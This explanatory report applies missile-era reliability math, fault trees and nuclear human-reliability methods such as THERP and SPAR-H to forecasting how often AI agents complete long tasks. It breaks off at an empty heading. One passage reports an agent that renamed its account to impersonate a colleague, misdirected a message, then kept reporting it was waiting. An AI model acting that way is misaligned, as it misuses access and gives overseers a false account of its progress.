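# Series-system reliability and human reliability analysis as models of AI success on long procedures

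## Background: chains of steps in engineering, in human work and in AI tasks

Series-system reliability is the part of engineering that deals with systems that work only if every part works. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at required actions, such as closing a valve or reading a gauge. Engineers developed the two for weapons and power plants, and analysts still combine them to estimate the risk of a nuclear accident. The same tools may now help estimate how likely an AI system is to finish a long job correctly if it can do each step.

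Suppose a company asks a language-model agent, which is a language model that uses tools in a loop of actions and observations, to move an old billing application from one database to another. The job has 60 steps, including exporting the tables, converting the dates, renaming some columns, rewriting the queries that use those columns, running the tests and finally deleting the old copy. Engineers have tested each step alone, from a correct starting point, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The simplest calculation multiplies 0.99 by itself 60 times and predicts a correct migration about 55% of the time. The prediction rises to 94% if the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and falls to about 5% if it gets each step right 95% of the time.

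That calculation could be badly wrong. If the agent gives a column the wrong name at step 12, it will probably write the wrong queries at step 40, however good it is at writing queries. But the tests at step 45 may expose the wrong name, and the agent can then fix it. Engineers first encountered the multiplication when working on missiles, and found these complications later, when they tried to treat people as parts of a system.

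### Missiles and the product rule

During the Second World War, equipment with many good parts often did not work. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, 60% to 75% of vacuum tubes in radio communications equipment were failing. The best-known case is the V-1, a German flying bomb. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, report that the first ten all failed, either on the launching pad or by coming down early in the English Channel, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a consultant on the project, analysed the missile as a system that works only if all its components work. By Lusser's product rule, the reliability of such a system is the product of its components' reliabilities, under assumptions that need checking in each case.

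By 1952 American missile engineers were using the rule as a warning. In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, Carhart (1952) defined reliability as the probability that a component or system performs its required function under operational conditions for a specified time. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, has a reliability of about 60%, and one with 300 such components has a reliability of 5%.

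Carhart also gave the record of the V-2, the larger German rocket. Only two of the first eighteen succeeded. The success rate reached 75% or 80% in combat, but when the Americans fired 68 captured V-2s after the war, with help from German technical staff, only 32 worked. The rocket had about 30,000 parts. If all of them had been essential and had failed independently, a 75% success rate would have required each part to fail only about once in 100,000 flights. Launching 68 rockets is not enough to measure such a low failure rate. The launches also revealed little about what had gone wrong, as the Americans established the cause of only six of their 36 failures. Engineers therefore had good reason to test parts separately and calculate the reliability of the whole rocket, which required assumptions about how the parts behave together.

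Analysts did not always state those assumptions. *Practical Reliability, Volume IV*, a guide to prediction that the Research Triangle Institute wrote for NASA, listed several that were usually left implicit. Analysts treated each item as simply good or bad, assumed independence "liberally", and tended to leave out the people who operated the equipment.

### People as parts of a system

By the early 1950s, Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated how far human errors would degrade a nuclear weapon system. Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, described a refined version of the method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The analyst lists the human operations in a procedure, estimates an error rate for each, and works out how the errors would affect the system. Swain wrote that the general steps were those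 of an ordinary reliability study, with humans in place of hardware.

According to Boring's *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (2012), Swain and colleagues spent much of the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mainly for nuclear weapons assembly. In 1969 Swain discussed nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of the Danish laboratory Risø, and by 1975 THERP was part of WASH-1400, Norman Rasmussen's study of accident risks at American commercial nuclear plants. Høyland and Rausand call WASH-1400, despite its weaknesses, the first serious safety analysis of a system as complicated as a nuclear power plant.

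WASH-1400 contained only summaries of the human error analysis, and readers had trouble seeing where the numbers came from, so the two analysts responsible, Swain and Henry Guttmann, wrote a manual. The draft, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), supplies methods, models and a large set of human error probabilities (HEPs), each the probability that a person fails at a specified action when it is called for. The final version appeared in 1983. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still presents THERP as one of the techniques analysts use to quantify human error.

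Three cautions in the draft matter for anyone borrowing the method. Swain and Guttmann extrapolated most of the probabilities from related data, sometimes only marginally related, or relied on their own judgement. The handbook covers people who intend to do the right thing and leaves out deliberate harm, so a similar estimate for an AI agent would leave out sabotage. Swain and Guttmann also thought that inexperienced analysts' most frequent mistake was to ignore how operators affect one another and how equipment and conditions affect them, which usually makes an analysis too optimistic.

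### Conditional probability and independence

That last caution is about conditional probability. A probability of success is the share of attempts that would succeed over many repetitions under the same conditions. A conditional probability is the same kind of share, counted only among the attempts in which some other event has happened.

In 1,000 hypothetical runs of the migration, the agent misnames a column at step 12 in 10 runs. At step 40, where it rewrites the queries, it makes an error in 9 of those 10 runs and in 10 of the other 990. The probability of an error at step 40 is therefore 1.9% overall (19 in 1,000), 90% after an error at step 12, and about 1% after a correct step 12. Two steps are independent when knowing how one went gives no reason to revise the estimate for the other, so steps 12 and 40 are dependent.

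The example also shows why a figure for "step accuracy", the probability that a given step is done correctly, needs to specify which runs it covers. The agent's accuracy at step 40 is 98.1% averaged over real runs, but about 99% in runs where step 12 went right. An engineer who tests step 40 alone, on a database with correct column names, will also get close to 99% if the test resembles the real situation. Estimating the chance of an error-free run requires the accuracy of each step when all earlier steps were correct. The average over real runs is unsuitable because it includes steps taken after earlier errors.

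Independence also matters for backups. Carhart considered a missile whose guidance system fails one time in four. If a second system takes over when the first fails, the missile is lost only if both fail. Carhart multiplied 1/4 by 1/4 to get 1/16, so the backup raises reliability from 75% to 94%. The multiplication is correct if the two systems fail independently. But Carhart also mentioned that high temperatures in flight can impair electron tubes in guidance equipment, and heat could affect both systems at once. If the second system fails half the time when the first has failed, the chance that both fail is 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8, and reliability is 87.5%. If whatever disables the first always disables the second, reliability stays at 75%.

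### Errors and failures

In this report, an error is a wrong state, such as a column with the wrong name or a valve in the wrong position, and a failure means that the task itself is not accomplished. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, take this distinction from the literature on dependable computing, along with a third term, "fault", for a possible cause of an error.

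In HRA, "human error" usually means the act itself: leaving out a step, doing it wrongly, out of order or too late, or adding a step that does not belong. Swain counted such an act as an error only if it could reduce the system's chance of meeting its goals. By that definition, a technician who labels a box in the wrong colour has made no error if the colour cannot affect those goals.

Most errors do not cause failures. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for American nuclear regulators, gives the example of a lecturer who stumbles over a word but is still understood. Many errors that could have had consequences do not, because the person who made them, a colleague or a safety system detects them. Detecting and correcting an error before it makes the task fail is called recovery.

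Other errors go unnoticed for a long time. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, staff had switched off and tagged some standby pumps. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) uses the case to explain latent errors, which have no immediate effect but become important when something else goes wrong. The pumps' being unavailable mattered only once the plant needed cooling water. In the migration, a bad export at step 5 could likewise have no visible effect until the agent deletes the old copy at step 60, although it would have been easy to repair an hour earlier.

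### Language-model agents and their scores

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding what Wang and colleagues call a harness, which is software that assembles the model's input, carries out the model's tool calls, keeps track of the state of the work, and schedules checks and recovery. For example, if the model writes a command to export a table, the harness runs the command and puts the result into the next input. This repeats until the agent reports that the job is finished or runs out of time or money. The full sequence of states, actions and observations is called the trajectory.

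Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a message addressed to Alex, containing the question, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository.

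The agent in that task took 98 actions, but only two of them, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single count defines a long task. Actions, tool calls, elapsed time and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) can all give different measures of its length. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, a run can exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple. An agent that keeps failing and retrying can also use eighty operations on a twenty-operation task. A count taken from finished runs therefore reflects both the length of the task and the trouble the agent had with it. This is one reason some researchers instead measure a task by the time a human needs for it.

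A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Each task typically has a starting environment, an instruction and a check on the result. For the migration, the check might compare the records in the two databases and run tests that the agent has not seen. Each attempt, called a run, passes or fails, and the agent's success rate is the share of runs that pass. Some benchmarks give partial credit, but pass or fail is the score that fits a series system.

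A final pass or fail result leaves out much of what happened during the run. An agent may pass after making and repairing ten errors, or fail after making one. The final check can also miss important conduct. Wang and colleagues separate task completion, where the final state meets the goal, from policy-compliant completion, where the agent also had permission for every action. An agent that reads confidential customer files without permission while completing a migration correctly achieves only task completion. A success rate over many tasks averages easy and hard ones, so it may differ greatly from the rate on any particular task.

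### What a forecast of a long procedure needs

The outcome of the 60-step migration depends heavily on facts that a single per-step error rate does not include. The four invented cases below all start from a 1% chance of error per step.

| Case | Chance that the migration succeeds |
|---|---|
| Steps are independent, all migrations are equally hard, and any error is fatal | 55% |
| All the errors fall in the same runs: one run in 100 goes wrong at every step, and the other 99 are clean | 99% |
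| Steps are independent, but the agent finds and repairs nine errors in ten | 94% |
| Half of the migrations are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with a 2% chance of error per step | 65% |

A forecast therefore has to account for the success rate of each step, how errors depend on one another, how often the agent recovers from them, and how much tasks differ in difficulty. Analysts have used human reliability analysis to model dependence and recovery for decades, but its estimates are of human performance.

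There are obvious reasons to expect human and AI reliability to differ. Kelly and Boring point out that human reliability varies over the day, and that machines, unlike people, do not have bad days. A language model does not get tired, but two runs of the same model share everything it learned in training, including its misconceptions, whereas a second human operator brings a different history. An agent also works from a record of its own earlier actions, so a wrong column name from step 12 may still be in that record at step 40. The agent could then repeat the mistake or notice it. Which happens more often is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

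## The series system: when step probabilities may be multiplied

### The product rule

The probability that all n steps of a series system go right is the probability that step 1 goes right, times the probability that step 2 goes right if step 1 did, times the probability that step 3 goes right if both earlier steps did, and so on. This chain rule holds whether or not the steps are independent. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, apply it to an explosion of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. They multiply the probability of a leak by the probability that a leak is large enough to explode, and then by the probability that a leak of that size meets an ignition source.

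The chain rule is hard to use on the 60-step migration, because engineers rarely know how accurate step 40 is after 39 correct steps. They are more likely to know how accurate it is alone. If the steps are independent and the tests resemble real use, the two figures are the same, and Lusser's product rule gives the reliability R of the whole procedure:

R = p1 × p2 × … × pn

where p1 is the accuracy of step 1 measured alone, p2 that of step 2, and so on. One weak step can dominate this product. If 59 steps are 99.9% accurate and the last is 80% accurate, R is about 75%, and perfecting the other 59 would raise it only to 80%.

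If all the steps have the same accuracy p, the product becomes R = p^n. This formula is still common in writing about AI agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses it to argue that 99% accuracy per step is too low for business use, since it gives 90.4% success over 10 steps, 36.6% over 100 and 0.004% over 1,000. Wang and colleagues call it only a baseline, because dependence and recovery can make the true success rate much higher or lower.

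### The length that a given accuracy allows

The formula also works in reverse. To find the length H at which success falls to a chosen rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms, which gives

H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this result as Proposition 1, assuming that step accuracy is constant and independent and that the model never corrects itself. The success rate drops below one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99, and at 693 steps when p = 0.999. The table gives the longest task, in whole steps, that meets each success rate.

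| Step accuracy | At least 50% success | At least 90% success | At least 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

Small gains in per-step accuracy, p, matter much more when accuracy is already high. Raising p from 90% to 90.9% adds less than one step to H, the length at which success is 50%. The same 0.9-point gain from 99% to 99.9% adds 624 steps. Near p = 1, H is about ln 2 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. The number of steps gained per point of accuracy grows as 1/(1 − p)².

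Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress on short tests can look slow while the length of feasible tasks keeps doubling. For example, step accuracy has to rise only from 99.86% to 99.93% for the feasible length to go from 512 steps to 1,024.

The same sensitivity makes forecasts imprecise. If an engineer tests a step 1,000 times and sees five errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.16% to 1.2%, which corresponds to a 50% length of about 60 steps to more than 400.

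### Fault trees

Many tasks include alternative routes, which engineers model with fault trees because a single product of step probabilities cannot represent them. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for American nuclear regulators, and Stamatelatos and colleagues later adapted the handbook for NASA.

A fault tree starts from the failure the analyst wants to explain, called the top event, and works down to basic events such as a tool crash. Any one event under an OR gate is enough to cause the event above the gate, while events under an AND gate cause it only if they all happen. A series system can be drawn as a fault tree with one OR gate over the failures of all its steps.

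In a fault tree for a simplified database migration, the top event, "the migration fails", sits above an OR gate with three inputs: the agent misreads the structure of the database (1%), it rewrites the queries wrongly (2%), or the data never reach the new database. The third input has an AND gate below it, because the agent has two ways to copy the data and both must fail. It can use a bulk-export tool, which fails 10% of the time, or copy row by row, which fails 5% of the time.

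A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. The three in this tree are the misread structure, the wrong queries, and the failure of both copying methods together. If the basic events are independent, the cut sets have probabilities of 1%, 2% and 0.5%, which add up to 3.5%. Multiplying all four success rates, as if the agent needed both copying methods, would give a failure probability of 17%.

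Adding up the probabilities of the cut sets is called the rare-event approximation. For two events A and B under an OR gate, the exact probability is P(A) + P(B) minus the probability that both happen, and the approximation drops the last term. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that the sum is never too low and is accurate for independent events with probabilities below 10%. In the migration, the exact figure is 3.47%. But the overestimate grows with the number of steps. For 60 independent steps with a 1% error rate each, the sum is 60%, while the true chance of at least one error is 45%.

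The sum of the steps' error probabilities is still useful as an upper limit on the chance of any error, because it holds however the steps depend on one another. If each of 60 steps goes wrong in 1% of real runs, between 40% and 99% of runs are free of errors. The product rule, which assumes the steps are independent, gives 55%.

Shared causes need particular care. Suppose both copying methods use the same password, which has expired in 2% of cases. The expired password is then a cut set by itself, and the total rises to 5.5%. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if an analyst gives one event two names, the software will count a single failure under an AND gate as two. In this tree, that mistake would lower the estimate from 5.5% to 3.8%.

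### Five premises

Early in the Apollo project, NASA estimated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the estimate was so low that it discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. A low value of p^n can mean that the system is unreliable or that one of the formula's five premises is false.

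The first premise is that every step is necessary. An agent looking for a company's founding year might search ten websites but need only one to succeed. If each search independently has a 70% chance of success, multiplying the ten probabilities gives 3%, although the agent is almost certain to find the answer.

Grading can also violate this premise. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long sequences of calls to software services, running each segment both alone and as part of a chain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments alone, which predicts about 35% success over 20 segments, but it passed 72.7% of the full chains. The chain score covers only the final result and the earlier checks that later work depends on, so an agent can pass a chain without meeting every requirement of the separate tests. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the 38-point gap partly to this difference in grading and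 partly to genuine competence, so the gap doesn't measure only how well the agent copes with long tasks.

The second premise, that the first error is fatal, is false whenever an agent notices and repairs a mistake. For example, an agent that misspells a function name will usually get an error message when it runs the program, and can then correct the name. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) keeps the product rule for such cases but replaces p with the accuracy of a step after checking and repair.

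Third, the forecaster has to know the step rates in the conditions of use. An engineer might test date conversion on a sample whose dates all have one format, then run the agent on thirty years of records that clerks typed by hand. Conditions can also change within a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), step accuracy averaged over real runs fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Those averages do not show how much accuracy would fall if all the earlier steps had been correct.

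In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the product rule predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model succeeded on 22.2%. For another model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. *Beyond pass@1* takes this as evidence that errors are correlated across steps. But no earlier subtask could have caused the first one to fail, so a simpler explanation is that the first subtask is harder inside a long task, perhaps because the instructions are longer.

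Average success over all ten models, by contrast, fell less than multiplication predicts. It went from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the fourth power of 76.3% is only 34%. Averaging strong and weak models together accounts for some of that difference. Average success then rose slightly, to 52.1%, on the very long tasks, but a product of identical step probabilities cannot rise as steps are added.

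Fourth, the outcomes have to be independent. Suppose an agent converts 20 files and has a 5% chance of confusing days with months in any given file. If it chooses a date format separately for each file, it gets all 20 right 36% of the time. If it chooses once and uses that format for all of them, it gets all 20 right 95% of the time.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for dependence between errors in the shape of the success curve. On repetitive prediction tasks, the chance of getting a whole sequence right started to fall faster than exponentially at lengths of roughly 10 to 300 items. The paper's statistical model gives a plain exponential when positions are independent, even if some are harder than others, so the paper attributes the bend to errors that influence one another. An error rate that rises with task length would bend the curve in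 the same direction, so the curve does not show which explanation is right.

The last premise is that the division into steps is not arbitrary. Renaming four columns can count as one step with 96% accuracy or four steps with 99% accuracy, and the product is the same. But dividing the 60-step migration into 240 smaller steps and still assuming 99% for each wrongly cuts the predicted success rate from 55% to 9%. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to stop dividing at the highest level for which they have data, and quote the field's maxim "too much detail, too much uncertainty". For AI agents, a step could be a subtask, a tool call or a single token.

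### LeCun's argument about autoregressive models

The best-known use of p^n in AI treats each token as a step. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument in 2023. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

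In posts reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called autoregressive models "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The lecture slide did not mention independence, but LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview the same year (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors" (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*).

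Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions behind it, which are that errors occur at a constant rate, are independent and cannot be repaired. Even under all three assumptions, the formula allows for correct long answers. A model that gets half of its 10,000-token answers right would have an e of about 0.007%. Sinha and colleagues start from similar assumptions but reach an optimistic conclusion because they expect the error rate to keep falling.

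To justify his pessimism, LeCun therefore has to explain why e should stop falling. In the interview, he argued that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied to cover. This is a reason to expect failures on unfamiliar questions, but a much weaker reason to expect a constant risk at every token, since a model could fail on an unfamiliar question in its first sentence and answer a familiar one correctly at any length.

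Critics have mostly attacked the premise that errors are fatal. A commenter on the post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objected that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The probability of error then rises and later falls, whereas under (1 − e)^n it can only rise as n grows. The tree can include such cases if "correct answers" may contain a mistake and its correction. But then most slips no longer count as leaving the tree, and e is no longer the rate at which the model makes mistakes.

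A defender of LeCun in the same discussion offered a stronger version of the argument, which does not assume a constant error rate. A model that learns from human writing has little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. If it writes during a chess game that the queen was captured when it was not, it will choose later moves as if it had been, and may drift further from sensible play. The defender thought the remedy would be an enormous collection of model mistakes with corrections, and that such a collection would probably never exist. Developers have since widely adopted reinforcement learning, which gives models some of this practice because they learn from the results of their own attempts. Experiments on how agents behave after an error can test whether that practice is enough.

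Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the premise that all tokens carry the same risk. They separate k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the remaining n − k, which grammar and context largely determine. The probability of a correct answer becomes

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

with e_non close to zero once the model has enough context. What happens in long answers then depends on how k grows. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, and if k grows with the square root of n, it falls faster than that but more slowly than an exponential. If k stops growing, success levels off.

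The evidence for this slower growth is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. If that share stayed fixed as answers got longer, accuracy would still fall exponentially, but at a lower rate. With a 1% error rate per key token and no other errors, an answer of 10,000 tokens would contain 900 key tokens and be correct about 0.01% of the time. If it contained only 100 key tokens, the square root of its length, it would be correct 37% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues present the slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

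They also argue that errors cluster, because a wrong key token can lead to a long passage that is fluent and consistent with the mistake. This clustering undermines the assumption that errors are independent, but the answer is still wrong.

A limit on k is plausible for an essay that develops a few central claims. It is less plausible for the database migration, where twice as many tables would require about twice as many decisions. The product rule could then still describe the agent's success if the steps were decisions instead of tokens and the failure probability for each step were the chance that a decision goes wrong and stays wrong.

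## THERP: from a written procedure to a probability of failure

THERP treats a procedure as a series system whose parts are human actions. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, take the analyst through it step by step:

1. Break the procedure into actions.
2. List the errors that people are likely to make at each action.
3. Draw the errors as an event tree.
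4. Look up a probability for each error.
5. Adjust the probabilities for working conditions.
6. Adjust them for dependence between errors.
7. Add up the paths that end in failure.
8. Give credit for recovery.
9. Change the doubtful numbers and see how much the result moves.

Analysts usually go through the list more than once. They often calculate a first total without recovery, because they can skip that step if the chance of failure is already small enough. The example below leaves out dependence and recovery, which later sections correct for.

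### From a procedure to an event tree

In Bell and Swain's example, a reactor has a small coolant leak, and about an hour later the crew is working through a written emergency procedure. Some steps are outside the control room, so a senior operator has to send a junior operator to three levels of the plant. On the first level, the junior operator checks that a valve in a stairwell is closed. On the second, they open two large valves and check several others near the cooling pumps. On the third, they shut the floor drains and watertight doors of the pump rooms.

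The analyst asks the plant's operators to talk through the procedure, because its wording may not show what they do. At this plant, "verify" that a valve is closed means check it and close it if it is open. The operators also said they would probably start cooling down the reactor from memory instead of consulting the separate procedure for it.

The analyst then lists the likely errors. An error of omission is leaving out an action, and an error of commission is doing it wrongly, for example by turning the wrong valve or misreading a gauge. Bell and Swain judged errors of commission unlikely on all three levels. The stairwell has only one valve, the two large valves look nothing like the small ones around them, and the drain valves are the only ones under their grating. They also assumed that an operator who remembers to stop at a level will attempt everything there. That leaves four errors:

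- **A:** the senior operator forgets to give the order.
- **B:** the junior operator forgets the valve in the stairwell.
- **C:** the junior operator forgets the valves near the pumps.
- **D:** the junior operator forgets to seal the pump rooms.

Error A was missing from the analysts' table of actions. Bell and Swain added it because the other three tasks depend on the order, and they warn analysts not to assume that people will always do what they should.

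An HRA event tree starts at the top and splits in two at each action. The left branch is success, marked with a lowercase letter, and the right branch is an error, marked with a capital. In this example each error branch ends at once, because the engineers who modelled the plant treated any of the four errors as a failure. The tree therefore has one path to success (abcd) and four to failure (A, aB, abC and abcD). The probability of each path follows from the chain rule, as the product of the conditional probabilities of its branches.

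The analyst checks which errors would cause the system to fail, so as not to multiply in probabilities for steps that the task does not need. Bell and Swain listed 27 possible errors for the operators who stayed in the control room. The engineers classed nine as causes of failure and 16 as harmless to the system, and set two aside for separate analysis because of what had happened at Three Mile Island.

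### The tables of error probabilities

For each error, the analyst looks for the closest match in the tables of Swain and Guttmann's handbook. The matching entry gives the nominal human error probability (HEP), an estimate for ordinary conditions: qualified staff with at least six months in the job, no unusual stress, no protective clothing and an average standard of management.

The two editions of the handbook number their chapters and tables differently. The chapter on dependence is chapter 7 in Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft and chapter 10 in the 1983 final version. Table 20-8 covers inspection rounds in the draft and memory for spoken instructions in the final version. The table numbers here are those of Bell and Swain, who used the final version.

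| Error | Nominal HEP | Place in the 1983 handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to carry out a plant policy, such as giving a required order | 0.01 | Table 20-6, item 1 |
| Leaving out a step of a written procedure that has more than ten steps and no boxes to tick | 0.01 | Table 20-7, item 4 |
| Forgetting one of three spoken instructions | 0.01 | Table 20-8, item 3 |
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 | Table 20-10, item 2 |
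| Misreading a meter with a needle | 0.003 | Table 20-10, item 1 |
| Misreading a graph | 0.01 | Table 20-10, item 5 |
| Choosing the wrong control among similar ones that only labels tell apart | 0.003 | Table 20-12, item 2 |
| Choosing the wrong control in a set grouped by function | 0.001 | Table 20-12, item 3 |

Each entry in this table has an error factor of 3, which expresses the uncertainty in its nominal HEP. The analyst divides the HEP by this factor to get a lower bound and multiplies by it to get an upper bound, so an HEP of 0.01 has bounds of about 0.003 and 0.03. The handbook treats the nominal value as the median of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and the bounds as its 5th and 95th percentiles. But Bell and Swain point out that the bounds come from judgement and are not statistical confidence limits.

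Error A has an HEP of 0.01 from Table 20-6. The junior operator does not carry the written procedure and has to remember three spoken instructions, so errors B, C and D each have an HEP of 0.01 from Table 20-8. The chance that all four actions go right is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 96.1%, and the chance of failure is 3.9%.

### Performance shaping factors

The crew is dealing with an emergency, so the nominal values are too low. A performance shaping factor is any condition that makes errors more or less likely. It can be internal to the person, like skill or stress, or external, like noise or the layout of a control panel. Bell and Swain's specimen notes from a plant visit include switch labels mounted sideways and valve tags that are hard to read in poor light. The analyst can move an action's HEP towards its upper or lower bound if a condition affects only that action, and multiplies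 all the HEPs by a factor if the condition affects every action.

Table 20-16 of the handbook gives multipliers for stress. For experienced staff under moderately high stress, the analyst doubles the HEP of a step-by-step task and multiplies that of a "dynamic" task by five. A dynamic task, such as watching a gauge while doing other work, requires more continuous attention. All four actions are step-by-step, so their HEPs double to 0.02. The junior operator also has to wear hot and uncomfortable protective clothing, for which the handbook gives another factor of two, so the HEPs of B, C and D rise to 0.04.

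| Path to failure | What happens | Nominal probability | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The order is never given | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| aB | The stairwell valve is forgotten | 0.99% | 3.92% |
| abC | The valves near the pumps are forgotten | 0.98% | 3.76% |
| abcD | The pump rooms are left unsealed | 0.97% | 3.61% |
| Total | | 3.9% | 13.3% |

The two adjustments more than triple the estimate. Bell and Swain call doubling twice conservative and accept that some analysts would find it unreasonable.

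The uncertainty is larger still, because the adjusted HEPs have an error factor of 5. With all four at their lower bounds, the chance of failure is 2.8%, and with all four at their upper bounds, it is 54%. All four are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless something shifts them together, such as poor plant management, but the range is too wide for the ".3" in 13.3% to mean much.

An analysis this uncertain can still help an engineer compare designs. If the plant removed the need for protective clothing, B, C and D would fall to 0.02 and the total to 7.8%. For the control room, Bell and Swain tested replacing a paper chart recorder with a digital meter and redrawing a hard-to-read graph. After corrections for dependence and recovery, the two changes together lowered the chance of failure from 7.3% to 4.2%. One stated purpose of Swain and Guttmann's final handbook was to help users recognise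 equipment and procedures that are likely to cause errors.

### Why diagnosis has its own curves

The 13.3% applies only if the crew has already worked out what is wrong. Most of the handbook's HEPs are for rule-based actions, in which a person follows a known procedure in a familiar kind of situation. Much less information was available about errors of interpretation and decision-making. These also have no obvious place in the tables, which classify errors by action or equipment.

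The handbook therefore treats diagnosis separately. Its model gives the probability that the crew as a whole has not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event within a given number of minutes of a clear sign of trouble. This probability falls with time because the crew can take more readings and consult one another. The analyst works out the time available for diagnosis from how fast the accident develops and how long the necessary actions take. In one example from Kelly and Boring's training course, the reactor core would be damaged after six hours and the required actions take about three hours and 20 minutes, which leaves roughly two hours and 40 minutes for diagnosis.

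This kind of curve estimates how likely the crew is to fail to reach the right diagnosis in time. It does not show which wrong diagnosis they might make or what they would then do to the plant. Kelly and Boring therefore caution that time-based methods do not identify errors of commission.

### SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA

Finding a matching row for every action takes a lot of work. Kelly and Boring report that analysts often misuse THERP by putting a single number on a whole task without modelling its parts. SPAR-H, a simpler method that American nuclear regulators derived from THERP, is designed to rate a whole event at once. Its two base rates are 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking involved, and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies the base rate by weights for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and how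 the work is organised.

For example, Kelly and Boring estimate the chance that a crew fails to restore a plant's service water. They start from the action rate of 0.001 and multiply it by 10 because the crew has barely enough time, by 2 for high stress and by 5 for a highly complex task, which gives 0.1.

If the crew also had no written procedure (× 50), the product would be 5, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. With b for the base rate and F for the product of the weights,

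HEP = bF / (b(F − 1) + 1)

This gives 0.83 for the crew without a procedure, and lowers the original estimate only from 0.1 to 0.09.

The answer depends heavily on how the analyst describes the event. Kelly and Boring left out diagnosis in this example because they assumed it was fairly simple. Two years later they co-wrote more detailed guidance, *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), which tells analysts to include diagnosis unless they can justify leaving it out. The guidance also warns against double counting. A complex action takes longer, so an analyst may penalise it for both complexity and lack of time, although the two weights describe a single difficulty. Both weights are justified only if each problem would hurt performance by itself.

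IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the same regulators, starts from how thinking and teamwork can fail. It covers five functions: detecting information, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the action, and coordinating between teams. The analyst estimates a probability of failure for each function the task needs, based on conditions such as how familiar the situation is and how complete the information is. The method then combines these probabilities with the chance that the crew runs out of time. Because deciding has its own probability of failure, the method can account for a crew that reads every gauge correctly but chooses the wrong response, which is hard to place in THERP's tables of actions.

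### An agent that follows a written plan

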